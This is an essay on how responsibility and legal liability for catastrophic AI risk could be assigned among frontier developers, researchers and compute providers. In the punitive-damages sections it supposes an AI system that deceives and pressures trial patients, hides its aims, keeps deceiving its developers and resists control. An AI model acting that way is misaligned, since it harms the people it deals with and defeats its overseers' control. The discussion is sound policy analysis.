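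The argument does not excuse carelessness, however likely replacement is. A developer that stays and halves its own risk reduces the total risk to 8.7%, as long as its rivals don't become more dangerous in response. It also does not justify opposing rules that bind every developer, since those rules would stop the replacement too.

The argument that a developer should stay because others would be less careful is more troubling when every developer relies on it. The five developers can't each be more careful than the other four. They might all be more careful than any newcomer, and then each would be right not to quit on its own. But together they would still impose a 9.6% risk, which possibly none of them considers acceptable. A company that sincerely believes the argument should therefore want a binding limit on all of them, including itself.

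Some developers say they want this. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits that developers would commit not to cross until they can better understand and monitor AI behavior, as Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) report in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. Asking for a limit is much easier for a company than obeying one, so its response when legislators propose one is a better test of whether it wants limits.

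### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the explanation that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and wanted to protect its weights better and improve its alignment work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

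Amodei's case for building dangerous models at all depends partly on the claim that others would build them anyway. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued in September that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, adds that a careful company can improve the others. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in that practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

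If he is right, the replaceability argument understates the value of a careful developer, because its competitors would also become more dangerous if it left. But he concedes that the leading company has the most influence of this kind, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

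In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley defended this position with rough numbers. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, but only 60% when a rival does, stopping alone looks like a bad bet. But Anthropic provides the full 20-point advantage only if it is certain to get there first. If it has a one-in-four chance of being first, staying in the race raises humanity's odds only from 60% to 65%. If its presence also makes everyone hurry, and that lowers the odds by more than five points, humanity would be better off if Anthropic stopped. An OpenAI executive could also make the same argument with the companies' names reversed, and at least one of the two would be wrong.

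The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled how the delay affects the pace of AI. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives a median estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, and thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones, and Amodei proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests such waits in the AI Futures Project's model. For comparison, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) considers a cap on the share of compute that companies spend on making AI more capable.

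| Measure | Modeled delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new frontier model | 37 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new frontier model | 126 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year until AI progress accelerates explosively | Larsen and Dean |

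The figure is only two or three days largely because Anthropic delayed one training run while continuing its other research. It is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if Anthropic stopped altogether, and it doesn't prove that one company's restraint is useless because its rivals carry on.

It also leaves out the delay's stated purpose. If six weeks of extra work cut Anthropic's own risk from 2% to 1.5% in the five-developer example, the total would fall from 9.6% to 9.1%, even if the other four didn't slow down. Nobody outside the company can yet say whether the work will reduce the risk by anything like that much. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between training runs.

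Häggström was unimpressed by the 14-day wait. He had earlier compared Amodei's September plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) changed the 50 to 85. The comparison works only if one developer can end the danger by stopping. When five developers add to the same risk, one that slows down alone may slow the others only a little, though it can still be blamed for having joined them.

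### Should safety researchers leave?

The same argument comes up inside companies. In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research helped make modern AI possible, published an open letter to researchers he had trained or influenced, titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Bengio (2026) grants that researchers have real reasons to stay, including access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he argues that the companies' safety efforts are not slowing the race enough, and sometimes conflict with the aim of releasing the next model. He rejects the claim that America must win the race against China, and each American company's claim that only it can be trusted to win.

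The replaceability argument is stronger for a safety researcher than for the company. If a company leaves the field, it won't build its model, though another company might. If the person testing the model leaves, the company may still build it, but with worse tests. Bengio is addressing his request to the people whose departure is most likely to make a particular model more dangerous.

They can do useful work elsewhere, though. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join the evaluator METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argues that competition makes all frontier companies underinvest in safety because falling behind would do them too much harm. An outside evaluator can put pressure on all of them at once. Bengio also wants recruits for LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI. LawZero gives people another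 place to work, but it also gives him an interest in the advice.

Staff have more influence when they act together. A company that can replace one researcher in a few months would struggle to replace hundreds. Lifland and colleagues report that in the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace AI development. None of them had to quit to sign it, and no rival could cancel its effect by hiring someone else.

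### When nobody knows whose model did it

In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a fire that a railway had started may have merged with another fire before burning the plaintiff's property. Minnesota's Supreme Court held that the railway was liable if its fire was a substantial cause of the damage, even if the other fire would have done the same damage. If a developer's model helped cause a disaster, courts would probably give little weight to the argument that a competitor's model would have caused it anyway.

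Responsibility is harder to assign when only one defendant did the damage and nobody knows which. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired at a quail in the direction of a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He couldn't prove who had fired it. Because both careless hunters would otherwise have escaped liability, the California Supreme Court required each to prove that the pellet wasn't his. Neither could, so both were liable for the whole injury.

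*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) extended the idea to an industry. Judith Sindell said she had developed cancer because her mother took DES, a drug to prevent miscarriage, while pregnant with her. About 200 companies had made DES, and decades later she couldn't identify which one had made her mother's pills. The same court let her sue companies that together had supplied a substantial share of the market. Each would pay a share of the damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it couldn't have made the pills. A company with 20% of the sales would pay about 20% of each successful claim, so over many claims its payments should roughly match the harm it did.

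*Summers* fits some AI cases rather well. Suppose criminals use one of three models to write malware that shuts down hospitals, and all three developers had ignored the same known flaw. Developers often keep records of what users asked, so they are better placed than the hospitals to show whose model it was. That is a good reason to put the burden of proof on them. It would be unfair to put that burden on a developer that had taken proper care, and *Summers* doesn't support doing so, because both hunters in that case were careless.

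Market share is a poor way to divide liability among AI developers. DES was the same drug whoever made it, but AI models differ in how dangerous they are, and many American courts have refused to apply *Sindell* to products that differ in this way. Suppose one developer has 40% of all AI use and its model complies with 1% of dangerous requests, while another has 10% and its model complies with half. If dangerous requests are equally common among their users, the smaller developer's model complies with more than twelve times as many. Yet dividing damages by market share would make the larger developer pay four times as much.

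A court could instead divide damages by the risk each company created, if it had trustworthy tests of the models. This would also reward companies for taking precautions. Accumulative harm would still be difficult to divide, because there is no single identifiable injury like a closed hospital or an eye hit by a pellet. If several companies' products gradually destroy people's trust in what they read, a judge would have to estimate the total damage before dividing it.

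### Where 272 experts put the responsibility

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists in 37 countries which AI risks are worst, who is vulnerable to them and who should deal with them. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Three rounds took place between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed them all. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, from a list of 24, and scored seven kinds of actor from 1 to 5.

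| Actor | Responsibility (median) | Vulnerability (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose AI | 4–5 for nearly all risks | Typically 3–4 |
| Governments, regulators and standards bodies | 4–5 for most risks | Not summarized |
| Members of the public affected by AI | 2–3 for most risks | 4–5 for nearly all risks |
| Providers of compute, cloud services or data | Comparatively low | 2 for most risks |

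The people with the most power to reduce the risks are therefore not the people most exposed to them. Saeri and colleagues point out that this is also true of aviation and medicines, where mandatory standards, enforcement and liability make up for it. They add that AI has few comparable arrangements, and warn of an "accountability sink", in which so many parties share responsibility that none acts on it.

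The experts put the chance that competition between developers and states will cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 16.6% if nobody takes extra precautions, and at about 7% with cost-effective precautions. "Catastrophe" includes $100 billion in financial losses, so these figures are not comparable with estimates of extinction. The experts may also be more worried than colleagues who didn't take part, and 79% of the experts were from Europe or North America.

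The responsibility scores also need careful interpretation because they combine who is able to act, who ought to act and who contributes to the harm. A government might score highly because it can pass laws and a developer because it builds the model, which are different kinds of responsibility. The survey is good evidence that informed people don't accept "everyone is responsible" as an answer, but it can't settle how much a company owes. Saeri and colleagues say that the disagreement about responsibility is largely about values rather than facts.

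### What compute providers owe

The low score for compute providers seems right for a company that merely leases chips to a cloud provider and so controls little. It seems too low for the cloud provider itself, which knows who the customer is, how many chips it has rented and for how long, and can cut it off. (The survey put suppliers of compute and suppliers of data in one category, which may have blurred the result.)

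American law holds people liable for "negligent entrustment", as when someone lends a car to a driver he knows is drunk. The lender must know, or have reason to know, that the driver is unfit, but he doesn't have to intend a crash. A cloud provider that learns a customer is training a model to attack power stations would be in much the same position. Usually, though, the provider can tell that a customer is using 100,000 chips for five weeks, but not whether the model is dangerous, and customers have good reasons for not letting it inspect their data or weights.

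Lennart Heim and colleagues suggested in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that cloud providers could secure the machines, keep records of large-scale use, verify what customers report and sometimes enforce the rules. This division of work is sensible because providers don't have to become experts on AI safety. Before renting out enough compute for a frontier training run, a provider should at least find out who the customer is, ask for evidence that qualified outsiders have tested the customer's safeguards, and keep the power to suspend the work within hours. These requirements shouldn't apply to someone renting a few chips for a chemistry project.

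Cloud providers can also use the replaceability argument, saying that a customer they refuse will go to another provider. This is plausible for a customer who wants 100 chips but much less so for one who wants 300,000, because very few companies have that many, and those that do have usually promised them to someone else. A developer might split its work among several providers so that none of them sees how large the job is, which is a reason for providers to report very large customers to a common body.

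Some compute providers have conflicts of interest that make them poor judges of their customers. SpaceX trains its own models on the same campus where it rents chips to Anthropic, so it could gain a competitive advantage by suspending Anthropic and citing safety. It would also lose more than a billion dollars a month, which might tempt it to ignore a real danger. Neither motive should decide whether a customer is suspended, so someone independent has to set the grounds for suspension and hear appeals.

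Keeping honest records requires much less judgment. Larsen and Dean want AI companies to disclose regularly how they divide their compute between serving customers, safety work and making models more capable, and they want an independent auditor to check these reports. A cloud provider's records of which chips were busy and when would help the auditor spot a false report. They could also help show whether a developer that announced a six-week delay had really delayed its training run.

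## Can developers be made to pay for the risk they create?

Economists usually recommend charging whoever creates a danger, since deciding who is responsible for it doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to reduce it. If a developer had to pay for all the harm it risked, it would train a dangerous model only when the expected benefits exceeded the expected harm, and officials wouldn't have to tell it which safety measures to use. But after the worst harms, the developer would be unable to pay or nobody would be left to collect.

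### Taxes and bargains

The English economist Arthur Pigou argued in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) that an activity can cost society more than it costs whoever does it. His examples included railway engines whose sparks damaged the woods beside the track. A tax equal to the damage gives the railway the same reason to prevent fires that it would have if it owned the trees.

In the earlier example of a training run that would earn a company $2 billion and do outsiders $10 billion of expected damage, Pigou's tax would be $10 billion, so the company would drop the project. But Pigou also wanted governments to subsidize activities that benefit outsiders. If the government also paid the company a subsidy equal to outsiders' $15 billion of expected benefits, the company would go ahead, as it should.

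A company pays this kind of tax before anything goes wrong, so the tax works even if a disaster would bankrupt the company. But the government has to estimate the probability of a disaster, and if its estimate is ten times too low, the tax will be too. The money also goes to the government that collects it, so the tax helps people in other countries only by making a disaster less likely.

Ronald Coase, a British economist, argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that Pigou had overlooked the cost that protecting one party from harm imposes on the other. Suppose an extra herd would earn a rancher $3,000 and trample $5,000 worth of a farmer's crops. If the rancher has to pay for the crops, he won't buy the herd. If he doesn't have to, the farmer can offer him $4,000 not to buy it, which leaves both better off. The crops survive either way, but the law affects which man ends up richer.

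Such bargaining works only when it costs little, as Coase stressed. If it cost a developer $5 to explain a training run to each person and record the answer, asking everyone on Earth would cost $40 billion before any compensation. People who realized that the project needed their agreement could hold out for an enormous price. If instead the public had to pay the developer to stop, each person would do best to let others contribute, and the developer would have a reason to invent more threats.

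### Permission or payment

Guido Calabresi, a Yale law professor, and Douglas Melamed set out the choices in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972). Under a property rule, others need your agreement to take what you are entitled to, and you set the price. Under a liability rule, they can take it without your agreement if they pay a price set by a court or official. For example, a private buyer needs a homeowner's consent, but a government that wants the land for a road can pay the market value and take it.

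Applied to a dangerous training run, the two rules give four possibilities, depending on who starts with the entitlement.

| Who holds the entitlement | Property rule | Liability rule |
|---|---|---|
| The public, to be free of the risk | The developer needs everyone's permission | The developer may go ahead if it pays a set price |
| The developer, to do the training | The public has to buy the developer off | The public may stop the run if it pays a set price |

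An American court independently arrived at the bottom right possibility in the same year. In *Spur Industries v. Del E. Webb Development* (1972), a builder had put up a retirement town near a cattle feedlot in Arizona, and the smell and flies had become a nuisance. The state's supreme court made the feedlot move, but it made the builder pay for the move because he had chosen to build there.

Calabresi and Melamed thought liability rules make sense when bargaining would be too difficult. Drivers can't negotiate with every pedestrian, so the law lets them drive and makes them pay for accidents. A developer can argue that it should be treated the same way because it can't negotiate with 8 billion people. This is a good argument for ordinary risks, and it would answer much of the objection that nobody consented. But a liability rule protects people only if somebody can pay them. Calabresi and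 Melamed also described entitlements that the law doesn't allow people to sell at all, as when it refuses to enforce a slavery contract. Someone could reasonably put the survival of humanity in this group.

### Negligence and strict liability

In most American injury cases, the victim has to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. Under a formula Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a defendant is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose $1 billion of extra testing would reduce the chance of a $50 trillion catastrophe from 1% to 0.9%. The testing would reduce the expected damage by $50 billion, so a developer that skipped it would be negligent.

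In practice, courts ask about a much narrower set of choices. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of a driver who runs someone over with an SUV. A court would ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger to others. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way. If a developer does all the standard tests and someone gets around the model's safeguards to run a huge scam, the developer probably isn't liable, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak. Courts would not review the decision to train a model that nobody knows how to make safe.

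Weil wants courts to apply strict liability, which makes people pay for harm they cause even if they took reasonable care. The law already applies it to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers. The doctrine goes back to *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), in which water from an English mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbor's coal mine.

American judges decide whether an activity is "abnormally dangerous" using the *Restatements*, influential summaries of case law by the American Law Institute. Under the second *Restatement*, they consider how likely and how severe the harm is, whether reasonable care could remove the risk, how common the activity is, whether the place is suitable, and how the activity's value compares with its danger. Under the third's shorter test, the activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable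 care, and must not be in common use.

Frontier training seems to pass most of this test if its developers' warnings are right. Very few companies train frontier models, so the activity is uncommon even though many people use chatbots. Blasting is likewise uncommon, though many people live in buildings whose foundations required it. The risk is foreseeable, since executives have publicly warned of it. A developer's best argument is that its own model carries no "highly significant" risk, and METR's low estimate for Anthropic's July models would support it. The doctrine also covers only physical harm, so it wouldn't apply if a model emptied bank accounts.

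Courts have been reluctant to extend the doctrine. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a tank car leaked a toxic, flammable chemical at a rail yard near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the shipper strictly liable because careful maintenance would have prevented the leak. That reasoning favors strict liability for AI if no known precaution is good enough.

Product liability may offer victims another route. A mother sued Character.AI after the suicide of her son, who had used its chatbot. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let her claim go ahead, treating the app as a product.

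### What the European directive covers

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI systems, whether it runs on the customer's own device or in the cloud. Injured people have to show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage. Both customers and bystanders can claim compensation.

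A family in Lisbon could use the directive if a defective AI system caused a fatal accident at a hospital. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, with no overall cap. It doesn't cover losses that businesses suffer, or free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

Two gaps matter more for catastrophic risk. A manufacturer is liable only if it put the product on the market, so the directive wouldn't cover a model that escaped during internal testing. And unless a country has chosen otherwise, a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers might often be able to use this defense because they don't fully understand how their models work, and that would reward them for releasing poorly understood models.

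### Would strict liability stop useful work?

Weil argues that strict liability would slow innovation, as some people fear, only when the expected harm came close to the benefits, which is when society should want caution. In Weil's view, if the benefits of faster AI outweigh the risks, developers and their customers should be willing to pay for the harm and carry on at about the same pace.

This isn't quite right, because developers don't receive all the benefits. In the example above, the company would earn $2 billion and pay $10 billion in expected damages, so it would cancel a run that was worth doing. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created. But this is a better argument for subsidizing useful AI than for exempting developers from liability, because a subsidy can go to a model that finds drugs,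 while a general exemption would also help the developer of the most dangerous model.

Other critics doubt that courts should have the leading role. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, for example, see liability mostly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the core policy problem, that developers of frontier AI put outsiders at risk. In a podcast interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), he adds that liability doesn't require the government to know which steps would make a system safe. Even the leading developers don't know that yet, he says, but they are better placed to find out. He wants a company that sees a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction to wait six months for better tools, whether or not a regulator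 has thought to require it.

Weil accepts that lawsuits won't make developers pay for every harm. Nobody can sue over the general spread of misinformation. A company that publishes details of its model may help others catch up and push its rivals to release models hastily, but someone harmed by a rival's model couldn't sue the first company for its part. Developers might also move abroad, and a court can't easily collect from a company with no assets in the court's country.

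### A firm that can't pay

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages it might owe, and damages beyond what it can pay don't deter it. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $50 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $500 billion, but the company can lose at most $1 trillion, so its expected liability is only $10 billion, or 2% of the expected harm. If safety work costing $20 billion would remove the danger, the company would lose money by doing it, even though the work would prevent expected harm worth 25 times its cost.

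The firm would also have no financial reason to pay for measures that limit the damage from a catastrophe, because it would lose everything whether the harm came to $2 trillion or $50 trillion.

A value of $1 trillion is realistic, since Oreskovic (2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*) reports that the share sale valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. But victims couldn't collect that much, because the shares would lose most of their value if the company caused a disaster, and its shareholders don't have to pay its debts. Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), in a commentary on the prospectus, says Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, which would pay for about 13,000 deaths at $10 million a life. If the firm in the example could pay only $131 billion, its expected liability would fall from $10 billion to $1.3 billion.

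Liability can still work for smaller disasters. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether developers could pay about $20 billion in damages. Insurers could feasibly cover most or all of that sum, and Anthropic could apparently pay it even without insurance. A developer that can pay that much has good financial reasons to prevent an accident that kills 2,000 people, but much weaker ones to prevent an accident that kills 2 million.

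Weil uses this problem to criticize a position Anthropic took in 2024, when California was considering a safety bill. The company wrote to legislators that the law should focus on "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes" instead of enforcing rules beforehand. Its chief executive had already signed the statement that AI might cause human extinction. Weil points out that nobody could sue after an extinction, so the policy would do nothing about the danger the chief executive had warned of.

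### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus describes the same problem from an investor's point of view. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted risk factors on 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages. They include the concern that advanced AI without enough safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

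Anthropic warns in its prospectus that after a catastrophic AI incident, "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," might have enough capacity to cover the harm (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It adds that its existing policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Weil told Filan in 2024 that insurance policies tended to top out at around $10 billion, enough to cover about 1,000 deaths.

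These warnings are partly standard practice, because securities law punishes companies that hide risks from investors, so lawyers list every danger they can think of. But a plaintiff could still cite them as evidence that Anthropic foresaw both a catastrophe and its own inability to pay for one.

Investors can also protect themselves in a way that other people can't, by reading the warnings and declining to buy. Sellers reports that the filing discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another contract party's losses without limit. The residents of Lisbon have no contract with Anthropic, so these indemnities don't protect them. Chakravorti (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that AI companies need a second prospectus about the risks to everyone else.

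Anthropic has a legal duty to consider outsiders because it is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must consider more than profit. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company must balance investors' financial interests with a public purpose and "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct". But under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that balance, so the people the company endangers can't.

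### Charging for near misses

Weil would address the judgment-proof problem with punitive damages, which American courts sometimes add to a victim's compensation to punish or deter. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that courts can deal with, its developer would also pay for having risked a catastrophe.

He imagines a drug company using an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part, and some of them become ill. A system that was better at hiding its aims might have waited for a chance to do something much worse. The trial is therefore evidence that the people who deployed the system took a larger risk than the participants' illnesses alone would suggest.

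The formula for one patient's punitive damages appears in an online post by Weil, *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (C<sub>P</sub> / C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> / E<sub>A</sub>)

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| N | Expected harm too large for any court to collect | $80 billion |
| C<sub>P</sub> | This patient's ordinary damages | $1 million |
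| C<sub>T</sub> | Total expected harm that courts can compensate | $100 million |
| E<sub>P</sub> | How closely preventing this kind of injury is linked to reducing N | 0.5 |
| E<sub>A</sub> | The average of that link across all the injuries that courts can compensate | 0.5 |

The figure for N assumes the system had Weil's one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. If each of 8 billion lives is worth $10 million, extinction would cost $80 quadrillion, and a millionth of that is $80 billion. The patient suffered a hundredth of the total injury, so she gets a hundredth of the $80 billion, or $800 million.

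The last fraction adjusts for how closely an injury is related to the catastrophe. If precautions that halve an injury's expected cost would also halve the catastrophic risk, the fraction is 1. If they would reduce that risk by only 10%, it is 0.2. A patient deliberately deceived by the system would therefore get more than a patient hurt by a printing error in a dosage table. The adjustment is meant to reward developers for reducing the catastrophic risk itself, so a company that prevented only printing errors would save little.

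The formula works only if C<sub>T</sub> is the harm a reasonable person would have expected *before* the launch. Suppose the trial had a one-in-ten chance of going wrong and causing patients $100 million in harm. The expected harm was $10 million, and the patients' punitive damages total $800 billion. A one-in-ten chance of paying $800 billion is an expected payment of $80 billion, which is the size of the risk. If courts instead estimated C<sub>T</sub> from the harm the system actually did, as Weil suggests they could, the patients would get $80 billion, and the developer's expected payment before the launch would be only $8 billion, a tenth of what it should be.

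### How far the near misses go

Punitive damages for near misses work only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Weil explains that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can account for harms up to 1,000 times the largest amount a developer can insure. With $10 billion of insurance, the limit is $10 trillion, equivalent to a million deaths. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, it falls to $100 billion, or 10,000 deaths.

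A developer also can't pay more than it owns, however many lawsuits it loses. The $1 trillion firm imposes $490 billion of expected harm beyond the $10 billion it already faces. To make up the difference, it would need a 49% chance of losing everything it owns in a lawsuit. If the most dangerous systems give no warning before they act, the chance will be far lower. Weil concedes that if warnings are rare, governments may need to approve systems before release, as they do with new drugs.

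Developers would have a strong reason to prevent the warnings without reducing the danger behind them. Replying to critics in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges this problem and says the formula must therefore weigh heavily the link between each injury and the catastrophe. That helps only if a court can measure the link. A company might train a model not to deceive patients but leave it just as likely to deceive its developers when more is at stake, and a jury might see only an improved safety record.

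*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) raises further objections, including that the punitive damages might violate the constitutional right to due process. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards more than nine times the victim's ordinary damages would be acceptable. In the example, the patient's award is 800 times her ordinary damages, and a nine-to-one limit would reduce it to $9 million. Current law also usually requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages. Weil knows that courts or legislatures would have to change these rules.

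The same paper casts doubt on how much a developer could learn from such indirect penalties. Weil thinks juries needn't be accurate in each case, as long as their errors aren't biased in one direction, because companies are deterred by the average award they expect. He would have people who test models estimate how likely it is that a system could cause particular disasters, and how likely it is that it would if it could. But there is no record of human extinctions to check for bias against, so juries could all be wrong in the same direction without anyone finding out.

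Giving $800 million to someone with a $1 million injury would also tempt people to get themselves slightly hurt. Legislatures could avoid this by sending most of the money to a public fund, as some American states do with part of punitive damages.

### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power companies have faced a similar problem since the 1950s, when private insurers wouldn't cover the worst accidents. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited the companies' liability. Operators now buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country has to contribute up to about $166 million for each of its reactors. Together, these cover roughly $16 billion, and Congress would have to decide how to handle any further losses.

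*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends a similar system for frontier AI. Developers would be strictly liable for serious accidents, up to a limit, and no one else would be liable. Victims would not have to sue everyone in the supply chain, and the limit would let insurers know the most they could lose. The paper answers the worry that a limit encourages recklessness by pointing out that a company can't pay more than it has anyway.

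Japan's experience supports that last point. Japanese law put no cap on what a nuclear operator owed, but Tokyo Electric Power couldn't pay all the claims after the 2011 Fukushima disaster, and the government had to rescue it with public money. A cap well below a company's wealth does change its incentives, though. Anthropic could lose $131 billion in cash without a cap, but only $16 billion with the nuclear cap. For the $1 trillion firm with a 1% risk, a $16 billion cap would reduce expected liability from $10 billion to $160 million.

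Weil therefore rejects the nuclear model, which he thinks makes sense only if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims. He also points out that regulators know how to make reactors safe, so nuclear safety never depended mainly on lawsuits.

The pooled fund is still useful when several developers add to the same danger. A nuclear operator that might have to pay for a competitor's accident has a reason to care how that competitor runs its plant. After Three Mile Island in 1979, American operators set up an institute to inspect one another, and five AI developers that shared a fund might do the same. But the fund couldn't cover the worst cases. If each developer promised $100 billion, the total would cover 1% of a $50 trillion catastrophe.

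Governments can pay more than insurers, so *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that they act as the insurer of last resort and charge each developer according to its risk. The fee would work much like Pigou's tax. But the paper acknowledges that governments couldn't pay damages for extinction either.

### Paying everyone in advance

An insurer could sell a developer a cheap policy against human extinction, because it would never have to pay a claim. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about AI, therefore proposed in 2023 that "apocalypse insurance" should pay out beforehand. A developer would pay every person it put at risk, and the amount would depend on how recklessly it behaved.

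Soares argued to libertarians who dislike regulation that gambling with someone's life, keeping the winnings and being unable to cover the losses is a kind of theft, which defenders of property should oppose. Airlines expose people on the ground to a tiny risk from falling planes, and could in principle pay each of them a tiny sum. Nozick thought that paying everyone exposed to a risk would usually cost too much to administer, but this objection is weaker when a few companies impose a large risk on everybody.

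One commenter on the proposal worked out a price for the whole industry:

1. The world is worth 20 years of its economic output. At about $100 trillion a year, that is $2,000 trillion.
2. Superforecasters put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, so the expected loss is $7.6 trillion.
3. In 77 equal yearly instalments, that comes to about $99 billion a year.

The industry might be able to afford that, since Anthropic alone had $16.8 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Each person on Earth would get about $12 a year. But the commenter called the figure a vast underestimate because it leaves out the value of human lives. At $10 million a life, the yearly bill would be close to $4 trillion.

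The same year, the economist Robin Hanson made a related proposal in which developers would still pay after an accident. He thinks an AI is unlikely to suddenly improve itself until it overpowers everyone, a scenario called "foom", but he suggested extra damages for accidents that resemble it. A developer would owe D = (M + H) × F<sup>N</sup>, where H is the harm, M and F are numbers that lawmakers choose, and N here is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the accident. The signs include the AI improving itself, intentionally deceiving people and resisting its owners' control.

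If H and M are both $1 million and F is 3, an accident with three warning signs would cost the developer $54 million, and one with all eight about $13 billion. A jury could count warning signs much more easily than estimate the chance of extinction, which Weil's formula requires. But the total might not match the real risk, because lawmakers would have to guess F. Unlike Soares's rule, Hanson's also works only if accidents happen first.

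### No price, or no sale

People disagree so much about the risk that they could hardly agree on a price for Soares's insurance. With the superforecasters' 0.38% and the commenter's value for the world, the bill is $7.6 trillion. With a 10% risk, like Hubinger's, and $10 million for each life, it is $8,000 trillion, about a thousand times as much. No industry could pay that, so choosing the higher figures would amount to a ban.

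Soares hoped that betting markets could help set the odds, but someone who bets on extinction can't collect if they win. Bettors can get around this by paying the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded Soares's institute, and Yudkowsky agreed to repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity was still around in 2030. The terms of such bets reflect interest rates and trust as well as the danger, so they would be a poor basis for billing developers trillions of dollars.

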